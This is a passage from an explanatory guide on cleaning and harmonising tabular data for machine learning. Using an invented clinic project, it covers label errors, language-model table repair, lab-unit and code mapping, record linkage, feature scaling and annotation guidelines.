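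The percentages depend on how the researchers designed the simulation, and real properties are harder to predict, which would weaken the model-based check. All the errors were also in the column the model learned to predict, so they were in effect label errors. When Manoj and colleagues skipped the step that gives less weight to values contradicted by other reports, the model's improvement over a simple baseline on their real crystal data fell from 0.456 to 0.373.

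### Experiments where cleaning changed little or did harm

Maurino's experiment measured the effects of label errors and feature errors separately. The task was to predict which borrowers would default, using a loan table that had 28,637 rows after preparation. Maurino corrupted 30% or 50% of the training data with one type of error at a time, trained common models on it and tested them on clean data. The score was *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The clinics' first model, with precision 60% and recall 75%, has an F1 of 0.67.

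Swapping 30% of the labels lowered F1 for every model reported. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple statistical method that did best on clean data, fell from 0.83 to 0.62. Errors in the features often appeared to help. With 30% duplicated rows, its F1 rose to 0.96, and with 30% of the values in one column missing, it averaged 0.88.

Four of the models improved under duplicates, missing values, outliers and noise alike, at both levels. Maurino suggests that mild disturbances help some models generalise, but the experiment did not test this. Copying rows adds no information, so it is hard to believe that it could bring such a gain. Gains from all four kinds of damage suggest that the baseline run on clean data differed in some other way. The fall caused by wrong labels is much easier to believe than the gains.

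Berti-Equille tested cleaning with TabPFN v2, a *tabular foundation model*. Such a model is trained in advance on a vast number of artificial tables. It then takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the test rows without adjusting its weights. Berti-Equille removed 15% of the feature values at random from ten public datasets and repeated each comparison with eight random splits. Accuracy averaged 0.841 with no cleaning, 0.842 after filling gaps with the mean and rescaling to a fixed range, and 0.843 with the best cleaning method found by search. These differences are well within the variation between splits. Another common method, filling gaps with the mean and then scaling to z-scores, lowered accuracy to 0.807, mostly because of two datasets.

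The model already rescales columns and marks gaps, so cleaning has little to add. Dropping rows can do harm, because the model learns from the rows in its input. Berti-Equille expects the model's uncertainty to shrink with the square root of the number of rows, so dropping 30% of them would raise it by about 20%. Gains were easier to find for rare classes. On datasets with few positive cases and some wrong labels, choosing the cleaning method by F1 instead of accuracy raised F1 (averaged over the classes) by 0.041 compared with no cleaning. In a separate test, changing the cut-off for a positive prediction gained 0.035 with either of the two ways Berti-Equille used to choose the cleaning.

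The same work shows why data workers lack a simple measure of what they achieve. Berti-Equille tried seven formulas for scoring a cleaning method automatically. One gave higher scores for filled cells and retained rows, so any method that filled every gap got a perfect score, whatever values it used. All ten datasets got a perfect score on this formula, although accuracy after cleaning ranged from 0.30 to 0.92.

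Earlier studies also found mixed results. *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2021) compared cleaning methods on 14 datasets with real errors, using seven kinds of model. It found that cleaning could help, make no clear difference or do harm, depending on the error, the dataset and the model. *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 26,000 evaluations on five datasets. In most cases, automated cleaning had no significant effect on accuracy or on fairness between groups such as men and women. When cleaning did affect fairness, it was more likely to worsen fairness than improve it.

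These experiments differ too much to average. Their large, believable effects come from errors in the labels, the column that the model predicts, while gaps and noise in the features often do little harm. The clinics should probably check the labels first. They should still check the features, because none of these experiments covers an error in the training data that changes once the model is in use, as when a laboratory switches units.

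### How language models clean tables

Zhou and colleagues list weaknesses of older cleaning tools, including that people have to write rules by hand and that the tools ignore what the data means. Language models help with both problems, and teams use them in three ways.

The most direct way to repair a table with a language model is to paste its rows into a prompt and ask for corrected cells. The cost grows with the table because the model has to process every row. *TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool of this type on a table of 200,000 tax records. The run cost $93.49, and the tool repaired almost nothing correctly.

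Alternatively, the model can derive rules from the table, such as that a city determines its state, and ordinary software then applies them. People can read and correct these rules, but they cover a narrow range of errors. A tool that generated text patterns and simple replacement rules had an F1 score that rounded to 0.00 on four of Wang and colleagues' six tables. F1 here combines the share of changes that were correct with the share of errors repaired.

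Wang and colleagues' system, TabClean, uses language models to write a complete cleaning program. A person first corrects a sample of 110 to 369 rows, which takes an hour or two. The models then diagnose the errors in the sample, plan the repairs and write Python code. The system runs the code on the sample, compares the result with the person's corrections, feeds the mistakes back to the models and keeps the best version.

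Every repair in the program has a condition, called a *guard*. For example, if the sample shows that 730, 7:30 and 07:30 AM should all become 07:30, the code changes a cell only when it can read the value as a time and the value is not already in that form. The models are instructed to leave a value alone if correcting it would need knowledge from outside the table.

TabClean had the best F1 on five of the six tables. At least 99% of its changes were correct on every table, but it repaired only 68% to 98% of the errors. On the tax table it reached an F1 of 0.99 in under five minutes and for eight cents, because the finished program runs without a language model. It did worse than two other tools on the hospital table, where many errors were in names and identifiers.

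Such scores can depend heavily on the answer key. On Rayyan, a table of 1,000 biomedical articles, Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.92 for TabClean. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) examined 461 of the repairs scored as correct and found that 434 followed one pattern, such as changing the date 1/1/13 to 1/13/01. They also compared 44 of the table's date errors with PubMed, the public index of medical papers. In 42 cases the value marked as an error had the right year, and in 43 the answer key had the wrong one. A spreadsheet had probably garbled the key, and the program learned the garbling from its sample. If a nurse makes the same mistake throughout the clinics' sample, a program like this will repeat it in every row.

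### Whether the model repairs or recalls

Public test tables describe real hospitals and films that appear in language models' training data. A model can therefore repair a damaged hospital name by recalling it from training. This does not help the clinics, because their patients are not in the training data.

Yang and colleagues tested eight models on the original tables, on fresh real records, and on copies with invented names. The copies kept the same errors in the same cells. One set of names used English words and the other meaningless syllables. Each prompt contained 20 rows about different hospitals or films, so that the model could not copy the answer from another row. These are the F1 scores of the four commercial models on hospital names, addresses and identifiers:

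| Model | Original | Fresh records | English-word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The models had probably not memorised the tables themselves. Yang and colleagues asked five of the eight models, including DeepSeek, to continue a table from its first rows and found no sign of memorisation. Scores were also higher on fresh records than on the originals. But 33 of the 34 hospitals in the fresh records were also in the original table, so the models could still have used what they had learned about those hospitals.

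Part of the drop was unavoidable, since a model can't work out a missing digit in an invented hospital's telephone number from the prompt. The film table gives a fairer test. In 190 rows the year was a range such as "2007 2008 2009", and the middle year was correct in 88% of them. DeepSeek chose the right year in 91% of these rows when the films were real, but in 18% when the same ranges appeared with invented English titles. GPT-6.1-Sol's score on syllable names came mostly from real repair. The researchers had built the names from only 24 syllables, which was enough to determine 95 of the names, and the model restored 74 of those.

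Scores for repairing formatting errors fell much less. On a table of beers where city and state had run together in one cell, seven of the eight models did about as well with invented names as with real ones. TabClean's programs, which use the whole table, also scored nearly as well after the hospitals were renamed. The clinics could therefore reasonably use a language model to tidy dates, but not to restore a damaged patient number. The tests ran with the models' reasoning off or set low and did not include Claude or Gemini, so other models or settings may do better.

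Models can also change values that should be kept because they conflict with familiar facts. Yang and colleagues changed the directors of 57 films, for example listing Stanley Kubrick for the 2008 film *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed, and treated the new names as correct. When the prompt only asked for cleaning, the commercial models replaced between 68% and 100% of these names with the real director. When instructed to trust the table over outside knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol replaced none, but DeepSeek still replaced 12 and Qwen3.8-Max 23. In a patient table, a model could similarly change an unusual but deliberate dose to the usual one. The clinics can catch this if the model only proposes changes and a nurse approves each one before it enters the table.

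## Giving records from different sources the same units, codes and names

The same fact can appear in several forms even in a table without errors. The clinics' records come from several practices and three laboratories, each with its own date order, units, test names and patient numbers. Someone has to choose one form for each and convert the rest. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right conversion often requires information that the table doesn't contain.

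### Dates and formats

The date 03/04/2025 means 3 April at one practice and 4 March at another. One such date doesn't show which order a practice uses, but a whole file usually does, because about 60% of the dates in a year have a day above 12. Once the team knows each practice's order, a program can rewrite every date in year-month-day form, such as 2025-04-03, which also sorts correctly as text.

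Some sources change dates on purpose. The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) pools patient records from US hospitals. As Hong, Laraway and colleagues explain in *Data Life Cycle*, one version of its data protects privacy by shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount, up to 180 days. The time between a patient's visits stays correct, but the calendar dates are wrong, so a team can't use them to put older records in the training set and newer ones in the test set.

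Small differences in spelling also make one unit or code look like two. *SurvBench* (2025), a program that prepares hospital records for machine learning, puts unit names in lower case, strips spaces and treats "F" and "deg F" as the same unit. *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Lung Cancer Data* (Declerck, Deschepper and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case at Ghent University Hospital. The diagnosis codes C34.1 and C34.10 both mean cancer of the upper lobe of the lung, but the project's dictionary listed only the shorter one, so the two ended up under different codes. Because of mismatches like this and gaps between the hospital's own systems, the first conversion succeeded for only about half of the patients. After repeated corrections, it succeeded for all but one.

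### Units

A blood glucose of 5.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) equals 99 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), because the conversion factor for glucose is 18. The factor depends on the substance. For creatinine, a waste product used to judge kidney function, *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives 11.312 between the same two units. Some conversions also need a subtraction. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, is reported as a percentage or in millimoles per mole (mmol/mol). *PRIME-CVD* (2026), an artificial dataset for teaching, converts the percentage x to mmol/mol with (x − 2.15) × 10.929, so 7% becomes 53 mmol/mol.

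Suppose the clinics have 1,000 glucose results with a true mean of 99 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 15, but a fifth of them are in mmol/L without being labelled as such. The mean of the column is then 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 80.3, and the standard deviation rises to about 40. A healthy patient at 5.5 mmol/L gets a robust z-score of about −4.3, beyond the usual cut-off of ±3.5, so a script that deletes outliers would remove a fifth of the patients. A diabetic patient at 11 mmol/L (198 mg/dL) would seem to have dangerously low blood sugar.

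Counting the results in each range exposes the fault:

| Value in the column | Results |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 200 |
| 20–40 | 0 |
| 40–60 | 4 |
| 60–80 | 78 |
| 80–100 | 339 |
| 100–120 | 314 |
| 120–140 | 62 |
| Over 140 | 3 |

This glucose column has two humps about a factor of 18 apart, with no values between them, whereas glucose recorded in a single unit would form one hump. The low group is almost certainly in mmol/L, and multiplying it by 18 converts it to mg/dL.

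This works on single values only when the two units give very different numbers. For haemoglobin, laboratory B's numbers are only 1.6 times laboratory C's, so the distributions overlap. The team can still compare whole laboratories. If it reads laboratory C's results as grams per decilitre, about 96% of that laboratory's patients fall below 100 grams per litre, compared with 1% at laboratory A. Reading them as mmol/L removes the difference.

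Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, standardised measurements in N3C, which then held 3.1 billion laboratory records from 55 institutions. They grouped related tests into 52 variables, such as body weight. For each variable they chose one target unit, worked out the conversion formulas, had clinicians review them, converted the values and removed any result outside an accepted range. When an institution gave no units for a test, they compared its values with those from other institutions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

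Of the non-missing values, 88.1% ended up in the target unit. Units were absent from 41% of the institutions' records, and the comparison supplied one for 78.2% of those, though some of the supplied units may be wrong. The method assumes that an institution's patients resemble everyone else's, but a kidney clinic's patients, for example, may actually have lower haemoglobin. N3C later extended the comparison to results whose stated unit does not fit the values. Stated units are sometimes wrong. *EHR2Trace* (2026), a system for converting hospital records, treats one temperature column labelled Celsius as Fahrenheit because of the range of its values.

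Naliyatthaliyazchayil (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, reports a larger effort on 6.34 billion results from about 10 million cancer patients. The share with the correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%. The program accepts a change only if the new value falls within a plausible range, which for glucose is 40 to 400 mg/dL. A result recorded as 0.099 g/dL converts to 99 mg/dL, which is within the range. A result recorded as 99 g/dL would convert to 99,000 mg/dL, so the program treats the unit as mg/dL with the "m" left out.

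In the 99.7% figure, a unit is correct if it matches the one in the study's own table, so a blank that the program filled wrongly would count as a success. The range is also a weak check on the sickest patients, because a real glucose of 600 in a diabetic emergency lies outside it, and that is the record clinics most need to get right. The company ConcertAI paid for the study, supplied its data and employed its researchers.

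*High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) took its target units from a published list, or used the most frequent unit where the list had none, but kept the original units when a conversion needed more than simple scaling. This avoids conversion errors but can leave different units in the same column. *SurvBench* logs how many rows it converts, so a sudden change in the count between two versions of the data shows that a source has switched units.

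### Code lists and common data models

Laboratories also use different names for the same test. A code list gives each test, diagnosis or drug one identifier, and a mapping table links every local name to the matching identifier. LOINC is the most widely used list for laboratory tests, and ICD-10 is a common one for diagnoses.

Mapping a few common names brings most of the benefit. *Transforming Primary Care Data* (Fruchart, Quindroit and colleagues, 2024) describes 20 years of records from a French health centre, where tidying spelling and abbreviations cut 3,003 laboratory test names to 2,312. The researchers mapped only 170 of these to LOINC, but those covered 88.1% of the results. Two experts chose the codes independently, and a third decided the 24.3% on which they disagreed. A team like the clinics' should also look at the unmapped names, because doctors may order a rare test only when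 they suspect something serious.

LOINC codes can split one test across more than one column, because glucose by mass and glucose in moles have separate codes. When Naliyatthaliyazchayil's program finds mmol/L on a record coded as glucose by mass, it changes the code and leaves the number as it is. Someone building a training table would still have to combine the two codes, as Bradwell and colleagues did by grouping tests before choosing units.

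A *common data model* also fixes the tables and columns. OMOP, which the research community OHDSI maintains, has standard tables for data such as measurements, diagnoses and drugs, and uses a standard concept number to identify what each row is about, so researchers can run the same analysis program at many hospitals. FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7, defines how systems exchange records. According to HL7's *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, FHIR stays close to the source system's terms and workflow, while OMOP loses some of that detail to make sites comparable.

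These standards leave a good deal open:

- **Units.** OMOP has a column for the unit but doesn't force every result of a test into the same one. In *EHR2Trace*'s conversion of MIMIC-IV, a large public hospital dataset, twelve laboratory codes failed a check for consistent units. On inspection, the cause was different notations for the same quantity.
- **Missing concepts.** Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, mapped 198 record definitions from openEHR, another health-record standard, to OMOP. They found no standard concept for 25 of the 291 main code fields.
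- **Crowded columns.** In the same work, 35 of the 87 OMOP columns in use received more than one kind of information, and 21 of those were dates. A date column might therefore hold different kinds of date in different rows.
- **Invented values.** OMOP requires an end date for every course of a drug. FHIR records often lack one, so the conversion has to estimate it.
- **Free text.** Ghent's records kept smoking, alcohol and drug use in one text box, and Declerck and colleagues lost smoking status entirely.
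- **Identity.** OMOP assumes that two different patient numbers are two different people. Any matching has to happen before the data go in, as InterHop's *Schéma OMOP v5.4* notes.

For a single project like the clinics', converting everything to OMOP is probably more work than it saves, but using its code lists and mappings would still help.

### What a mapping destroys, and why the original stays

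Mapping local codes to a standard list loses detail when the standard list is less detailed than the local one. Some records split class III of the New York Heart Association heart failure scale into IIIa and IIIb, but Kohler and colleagues had to map both to class III because the standard list had no codes for the subtypes. Similarly, if a clinic's own codes separate "anaemia, stable" from "anaemia, worsening", mapping both to a standard code for anaemia removes a difference that might make a letter urgent.

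A mapping can also add meaning that the original code didn't have. In *Data model harmonization for the All Of Us Research Program*, one billing code for a multiple birth with some babies liveborn and others stillborn maps to three OMOP codes, including one for "live birth". A search for live births then returns these records, which may not belong in the results.

How much shared units, codes and names matter depends on how the records are used. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* cites work by Hripcsak and colleagues, which found that translating billing codes into a clinical vocabulary made little difference to which patients a study selected. But averages can hide differences between groups. *Issues with variability in electronic health record data* (2022), a study of N3C, found that institutions recorded race and ethnicity differently, and that the resulting quality problems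 affected some groups more than others.

As with repaired values, keeping the original in its own column lets a team redo the mapping when the lists improve, which they do often. HL7's *Transformation Strategies & Best Practices* tells teams to preserve source codes exactly, including spaces, and to enter 0 where no standard concept exists. A name that maps to 0 this year may have a code next year. OHDSI's *August 2026 release community call 1* (2026), for example, announced more than 4,000 new laboratory tests. A team can also create its own concept, numbered two billion or higher to avoid collisions with official ones, as *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* did for local terms with no equivalent.

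### Matching columns between tables

Before joining two tables, a team has to decide which columns hold the same thing. A person can do this in an afternoon for three laboratories, but large studies need help from software. *Robust Automated Harmonization of Heterogeneous Data Through Ensemble Machine Learning* compared three long-running health studies, two of which had 14,717 and 22,147 variables. Those two studies have about 326 million possible pairs of variables, while the reference list for checking the program's matches between them held 352 pairs.

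Column headings help match columns across sources, but they can mislead. Columns headed "Hb" and "haemoglobin" match, while two columns headed "date" may hold the day a doctor wrote a letter and the day the clinic received it. Zhou and colleagues note that methods based on similar spelling struggle with abbreviations and synonyms, which language models handle better. Comparing a few rows, or the distributions of the values, catches many wrong matches.

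Columns from different sources can match partially. *CMEO*, a scheme for comparing clinical studies, distinguishes between columns with the same standard code, columns with closely related codes, and columns that can be calculated from others. For example, if one clinic records weight and another records only height and body mass index, the second clinic's weights can be calculated by multiplying the index by height squared. The scheme also compares units and time of measurement. A glucose measurement taken before breakfast and one taken after lunch may have the same name and unit, but no formula converts one into the other.

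### Deciding whether two records describe the same person

Suppose two clinics each have a list of 10,000 patients with no shared patient number. Comparing every record on one list with every record on the other means checking 100 million pairs, so software first narrows the candidates, for example to pairs with the same birth year. If patients are spread evenly over 80 birth years, each year has 125 people on each list, which leaves 80 × 125 × 125 = 1.25 million pairs. This step misses the match for any patient whose birth year is wrong on one list, so a careful team runs a second pass with another key, such as surname and postcode.

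The software then scores each remaining pair by how well the details agree. Suppose 2,000 people are on both lists with the right birth year. Their day and month of birth agree 95% of the time, since clerks make typing errors, and their surnames agree 90% of the time, since people marry and names get misspelt. Two different people share a birthday one time in 365 and a surname one time in 100. Two possible rules then give these results:

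| Rule for merging | Correct merges | False merges | Missed merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date of birth and surname | 1,710 | 34 | 290 |
| Same date of birth only | 1,900 | 3,419 | 100 |

The looser rule finds 190 more true matches and 3,385 more false ones. The stricter rule probably produces more false matches in practice than the table shows, because the calculation treats surname and birthday as independent. Twins share both, and usually an address too, so the rule also needs first names.

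A false merge mixes two people's blood results, but a missed merge is also harmful because it splits one patient's history in two, and the model may then not detect that haemoglobin has been falling for a year. For the patient table, the clinics should use the strict rule and have a person review the doubtful pairs. For the split into training and test sets, they should use the loose rule. Putting everyone with the same date of birth on the same side keeps 1,900 of the 2,000 patients from appearing on both sides, and a false match does no harm there because the split doesn't combine anyone's records.

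### Feature scaling

Once a column has a single unit, some models still need its numbers rescaled. The usual method is the z-score. Another, *min–max scaling*, maps a column onto the range 0 to 1:

scaled value = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Min–max scaling is sensitive to extreme values. If a single 999 remains in a haemoglobin column that otherwise runs from 52 to 180, every real value is scaled to between 0 and 0.14.

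Scaling matters most for models that measure distances, such as *nearest neighbours*, which predicts a patient's label from the most similar patients in the training set. For example, patient A has haemoglobin of 135 g/L and potassium of 6.5 mmol/L, which is dangerously high. Patient B has 136 and a normal 4.0, and patient C has 140 and 6.4. Without scaling, B is closer to A, at a distance of 2.7 against 5.0 for C, because a few grams of haemoglobin outweigh a serious difference in potassium. If the standard deviations are 15 for haemoglobin and 0.5 for potassium, dividing each value by its standard deviation puts B at a distance of 5.0 and C at 0.4, so C is the better match.

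Neural networks usually need scaling too, because one step size in training has to suit all the weights. So do linear models that penalise large weights, since the size of a weight depends on the feature's unit. Linear regression without a penalty gives the same predictions with or without scaling. Decision trees don't need scaling, because each split only compares a value with a threshold, and the threshold moves with the scale.

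The team should calculate the mean and standard deviation from the training set alone, to avoid data leakage. It should write the scaled values to a new column and keep the originals, because a nurse checking a flagged patient can interpret a haemoglobin of 105 g/L but not a scaled value of −2.

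## Writing labelling guidelines and supervising the people who follow them

The clinics in the invented project now have a patient table with consistent units, but none of their 10,000 letters is labelled. To label them, the clinics must decide what "urgent" covers, write down the definition, and supervise the people who apply it. Most teams take similar steps. They define the concept, choose the classes and the unit to label, write rules and borderline cases, pilot the guideline on a small sample, revise it, and test the annotators. They then label in batches that contain hidden test questions, review the results, and log the decisions.

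### The concept, the classes and the unit

The definition of "urgent" should follow from how the clinics will use the labels. Staff will pick out the urgent letters, so "urgent" should describe how soon the patient needs an appointment, not how ill the patient is. Someone with severe but stable kidney disease may be fine with an appointment in two months. If the guideline doesn't separate urgency from severity, some annotators will label severity, and the model will learn to find the sickest patients, who don't always need the earliest appointments.

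Two classes, "urgent" and "not urgent", match the two things staff can do with a letter. Harvey and colleagues recommend that annotators also have a way to mark an example as impossible to label. Without one they have to guess, and nobody can later tell the guesses from the other labels. A team can also use finer classes, such as "same day", "within two weeks" and "routine". It can merge these later, whereas splitting "urgent" later would mean rereading the letters. But annotators can disagree about each extra boundary.

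The unit is the piece of data that gets one label. Six of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed found it hard to choose a unit. One of them was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Labelling whole exchanges instead of sentences raised agreement between labellers, but an exchange that referred to a woman's sex life three times then counted only once, even though repetition affects listeners.

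One label per letter suits the clinics, because staff pull out whole letters. Annotators should see the model's inputs, which are the letter and the patient's row in the table. They shouldn't see later events, such as a hospital admission the following week, or they will label with hindsight that nobody has on the day a letter arrives. The scanned page also matters, because a doctor's red underlining disappears if software turns the letter into plain text.

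### Three versions of the rule for "urgent"

The clinics' first rule is short. "Mark a letter urgent if the patient needs to see a specialist quickly."

The second sets a limit. "Mark a letter urgent if the patient needs to see a specialist within two weeks of the letter's date."

The third is longer. "Mark a letter urgent if it mentions a finding on the attached list, such as haemoglobin below 80 grams per litre or a new breast lump, however the referring doctor words it. Also mark it urgent if the doctor asks for an appointment within two weeks and gives a medical reason. Mark it not urgent if a hospital has already treated the problem. If the letter doesn't contain enough information, choose 'cannot tell'."

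Seven letters, invented like the rules, show how much each version settles:

| Letter | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New breast lump; the doctor names no date | Open: does "quickly" mean two days or two weeks? | Urgent | Urgent |
| Haemoglobin 74; the doctor asks for an appointment "when convenient" | Open: does the result or the doctor's wording count? | Open, for the same reason | Urgent |
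| Headed "URGENT", about a mild rash of a year's standing | Open: does the heading count? | Open, for the same reason | Not urgent |
| Chest pain that a hospital treated last week; the doctor wants a follow-up | Open: does the hospital visit count? | Open, for the same reason | Not urgent |
| "Results as discussed by telephone", and nothing else | Open | Open | Cannot tell |
| The doctor asks for next week because the patient is too anxious to sleep | Open | Open | Open: is anxiety a medical reason? |
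| Haemoglobin was 74 last year and is now normal; routine check | Not urgent | Not urgent | Urgent, wrongly |

Version 2 settles only one more letter than version 1, because the time limit was only part of the problem. Under both, annotators make the medical judgement themselves, so two doctors may disagree and a clerk can hardly do the work. Version 3 puts most of that judgement into a list that doctors write once and a trained clerk can apply. It also creates a new kind of mistake, because the last letter matches the list word for word and every careful annotator would wrongly label it urgent. Adding "current" before "finding" fixes that. Version 3 also needs an order of priority, because a letter may mention a listed finding that a hospital has already treated.

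No list of rules covers every case, so annotators need a way to send a worrying letter to a doctor when no rule applies. Adding a rule for each new case eventually stops working, because people stop reading long documents carefully. Good examples save space. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), the guideline for labelling the sentiment of Setswana tweets had six worked examples per class. For the hardest boundary, it also had a rule that a factual statement about a bad event is neutral and openly critical wording is negative. *The Shape of Power* (2026), which labelled power relations in film dialogue, condensed its guideline after the first pilot and added worked examples. Its pilots and revisions took seven months.

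### One reading, or each annotator's own

The clinics' rules are all meant to make annotators apply the same interpretation. A team can instead ask annotators for their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind of guideline prescriptive and the second descriptive, and argues that a team should choose one deliberately.

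They tested the difference by having 60 annotators label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned the annotators to three groups of 20. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third got only a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Average agreement between annotators |
|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% |
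| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
| Short definition only | 72.5% |

Correcting for chance agreement widened the gap, to 0.78 for the detailed guidelines against 0.20 and 0.15 for the other two groups. Annotators given the short definition disagreed about as much as those giving opinions, and on broadly the same posts. A rule like the clinics' first version would probably do no better. The experiment covers only one task and a small set of posts. High agreement also shows only that the annotators applied the same reading, which could be a bad one.

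A prescriptive guideline is right when the model has to apply a policy. The clinics need one because two patients with the same symptoms should get the same treatment whoever reads their letters. Someone still has to choose the policy, and Röttger and colleagues warn that the views of people outside the discussion may be left out. Because the rule is written down, those people can at least see it and object.

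A descriptive guideline is right when the team wants to know how people's answers differ. If the clinics want to know whether their appointment letters frighten patients, they should ask many patients and keep all the answers. This is expensive. Röttger and colleagues cite one study that collected ratings from 641 people but covered only 15 examples. With three opinions per letter, nobody can distinguish a minority view from a mistake. Reducing the answers to a majority label discards the differences the team wanted to measure.

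They argue that many datasets follow neither design. The datasets' creators gave loose instructions and then treated the results as a single standard. The resulting labels record people's opinions poorly and don't apply any rule consistently.

### From the pilot to the final audit

A pilot tests the guideline. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), a scheme for labelling Chinese court decisions, states that the pilot isn't meant to produce usable data. Pilots are usually small. The pilot for *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of terms from papers on prion disease, used 20 abstracts, and the one for *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 samples.

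The clinics could pilot the guidelines on 50 letters. A random sample would include only about five urgent ones, so they should search for words like "bleeding" to find about 20 that are likely to be urgent. Three annotators label all 50 separately, then meet to discuss every disagreement and write a rule for each. At two minutes a letter, the reading takes five hours in total. If the clinics found a gap in the guidelines only after labelling all 10,000 letters, they might have to repeat 333 hours of work.

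Revision continues after the pilot. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of results from clinical trials, annotators refined the guideline on batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts before calling it "version 1". They still had to revise it while labelling the other 360, for instance to settle how to treat "or" in "grade 3 or worse". Each revision makes some earlier labels out of date. PrionNER's annotators therefore applied their later rulings to the abstracts they had already labelled. If the clinics store the guideline version with every label, they can do the same with less work. When they add the word "current", they need to reread only the letters labelled urgent under version 3 because of a listed finding.

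Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining steps in unusual detail in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* Over about eight months, they labelled the sentiment of about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, with 14 student annotators and 10 senior validators. They stopped changing the guideline after the pilot, which keeps the labels comparable but leaves no way to add a rule for a new kind of case. Revising the guideline between batches, and numbering each version, would suit the clinics better.

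Each annotator first had to pass a qualification test. All 14 passed, so the test may have been useful mainly as training. If most people fail such a test, the guideline is probably at fault. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual response to low scores as retraining the annotators or, preferably, improving the guideline.

During the main labelling work, Alim and colleagues hid comments with known answers among the others, at a rate of 2%. Annotators who did badly on these *gold questions* had to stop, retrain and requalify, and the team reviewed the batches those annotators had been working on.

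If 2% of the letters are gold letters, whose correct labels are already known, the clinics will quickly catch only the worst annotators. A batch of 500 letters then contains 10 gold letters. Suppose the clinics stop anyone who gets three or more of them wrong. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of being stopped, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing. If there are 50 gold letters and the clinics stop anyone who gets 10 or more wrong, those chances fall to about 2% and 4%. About half the gold letters should be urgent, because otherwise an annotator who marks everything "not urgent" could pass. An expert should also check the gold labels carefully, because a wrong label counts against annotators who read the letter properly.

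Two annotators labelled every comment independently. They gave the same label to 78.4% of the comments, and senior validators decided the rest, a step called adjudication. Two validators who had taken no part in adjudication then relabelled 2,000 comments without seeing the final labels, and their labels matched the final ones 94.2% of the time. The labels differed for about one comment in 17, mostly rhetorical questions and comments whose meaning depended on an emoji.

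The log for each disputed comment records both original labels, each annotator's confidence, the validator's decision and the final label. The clinics should also record the guideline version and the time of each label to help trace problems later.

### Five sources of bad labels

A low score on gold questions indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes, each with its own remedy. The clinic examples are invented.

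| Source | What goes wrong | Example at the clinics | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator doesn't follow the instructions | A tired annotator misses the haemoglobin result on page two | Give feedback, retrain, or remove the annotator |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't determine the label | "Quickly" | Rewrite the rule or change the classes |
| Impossibility | The data don't determine the label | "Results as discussed by telephone" | Recover the missing information or drop the letter |
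| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values or beliefs | Whether distress should move a patient up the queue | Have the team decide, and write the decision into the rule |
| Annotator identity | The wrong kind of annotator gave the label | The clinics ask patients whether a letter is frightening, and some pass the question to a chatbot | Remove those annotators' labels |

The remedy for subjectivity is meant for projects with prescriptive guidelines, because descriptive projects set out to collect differences of opinion. The list is based on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers in North America, so it is useful for diagnosis but does not show how common each listed source is.

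Managers often treat all five as carelessness. Harvey and colleagues cite *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (2025) for cases in which managers responded to low agreement by rejecting the work of many annotators and refusing to pay for it. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from ambiguous instructions or examples that are impossible to label, and rejecting work does not fix either problem.

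Suppose 10% of the clinics' letters depend on the meaning of "quickly", and careful annotators match the reviewer's reading on half of those and are right on 98% of the rest. Their overall score is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50%, or 93.2%. A manager who demands 95% would reject all of them, and equally careful replacements would also score 93.2%.

*Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports on fieldwork in China in 2023, including nine weeks that one author spent working in an annotation centre. Clients typically required more than 95% accuracy, and some required 98% or 99%. Managers enforced these targets with pay deductions, suspensions and unpaid retraining. Workers began to defer to machine output, which people at the centres often regarded as the likely truth. Where that happens, a high accuracy score may partly measure how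 well workers copy a machine.

A team can find the source of a problem with little effort. Many "cannot tell" answers suggest that the question can't be answered from the letters. The team can also ask annotators to label some of their earlier letters again after a few weeks. Someone who answers differently the second time is probably making errors, while someone who is consistent but differs from colleagues is reading the rule differently or has different values, and the team can ask which. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

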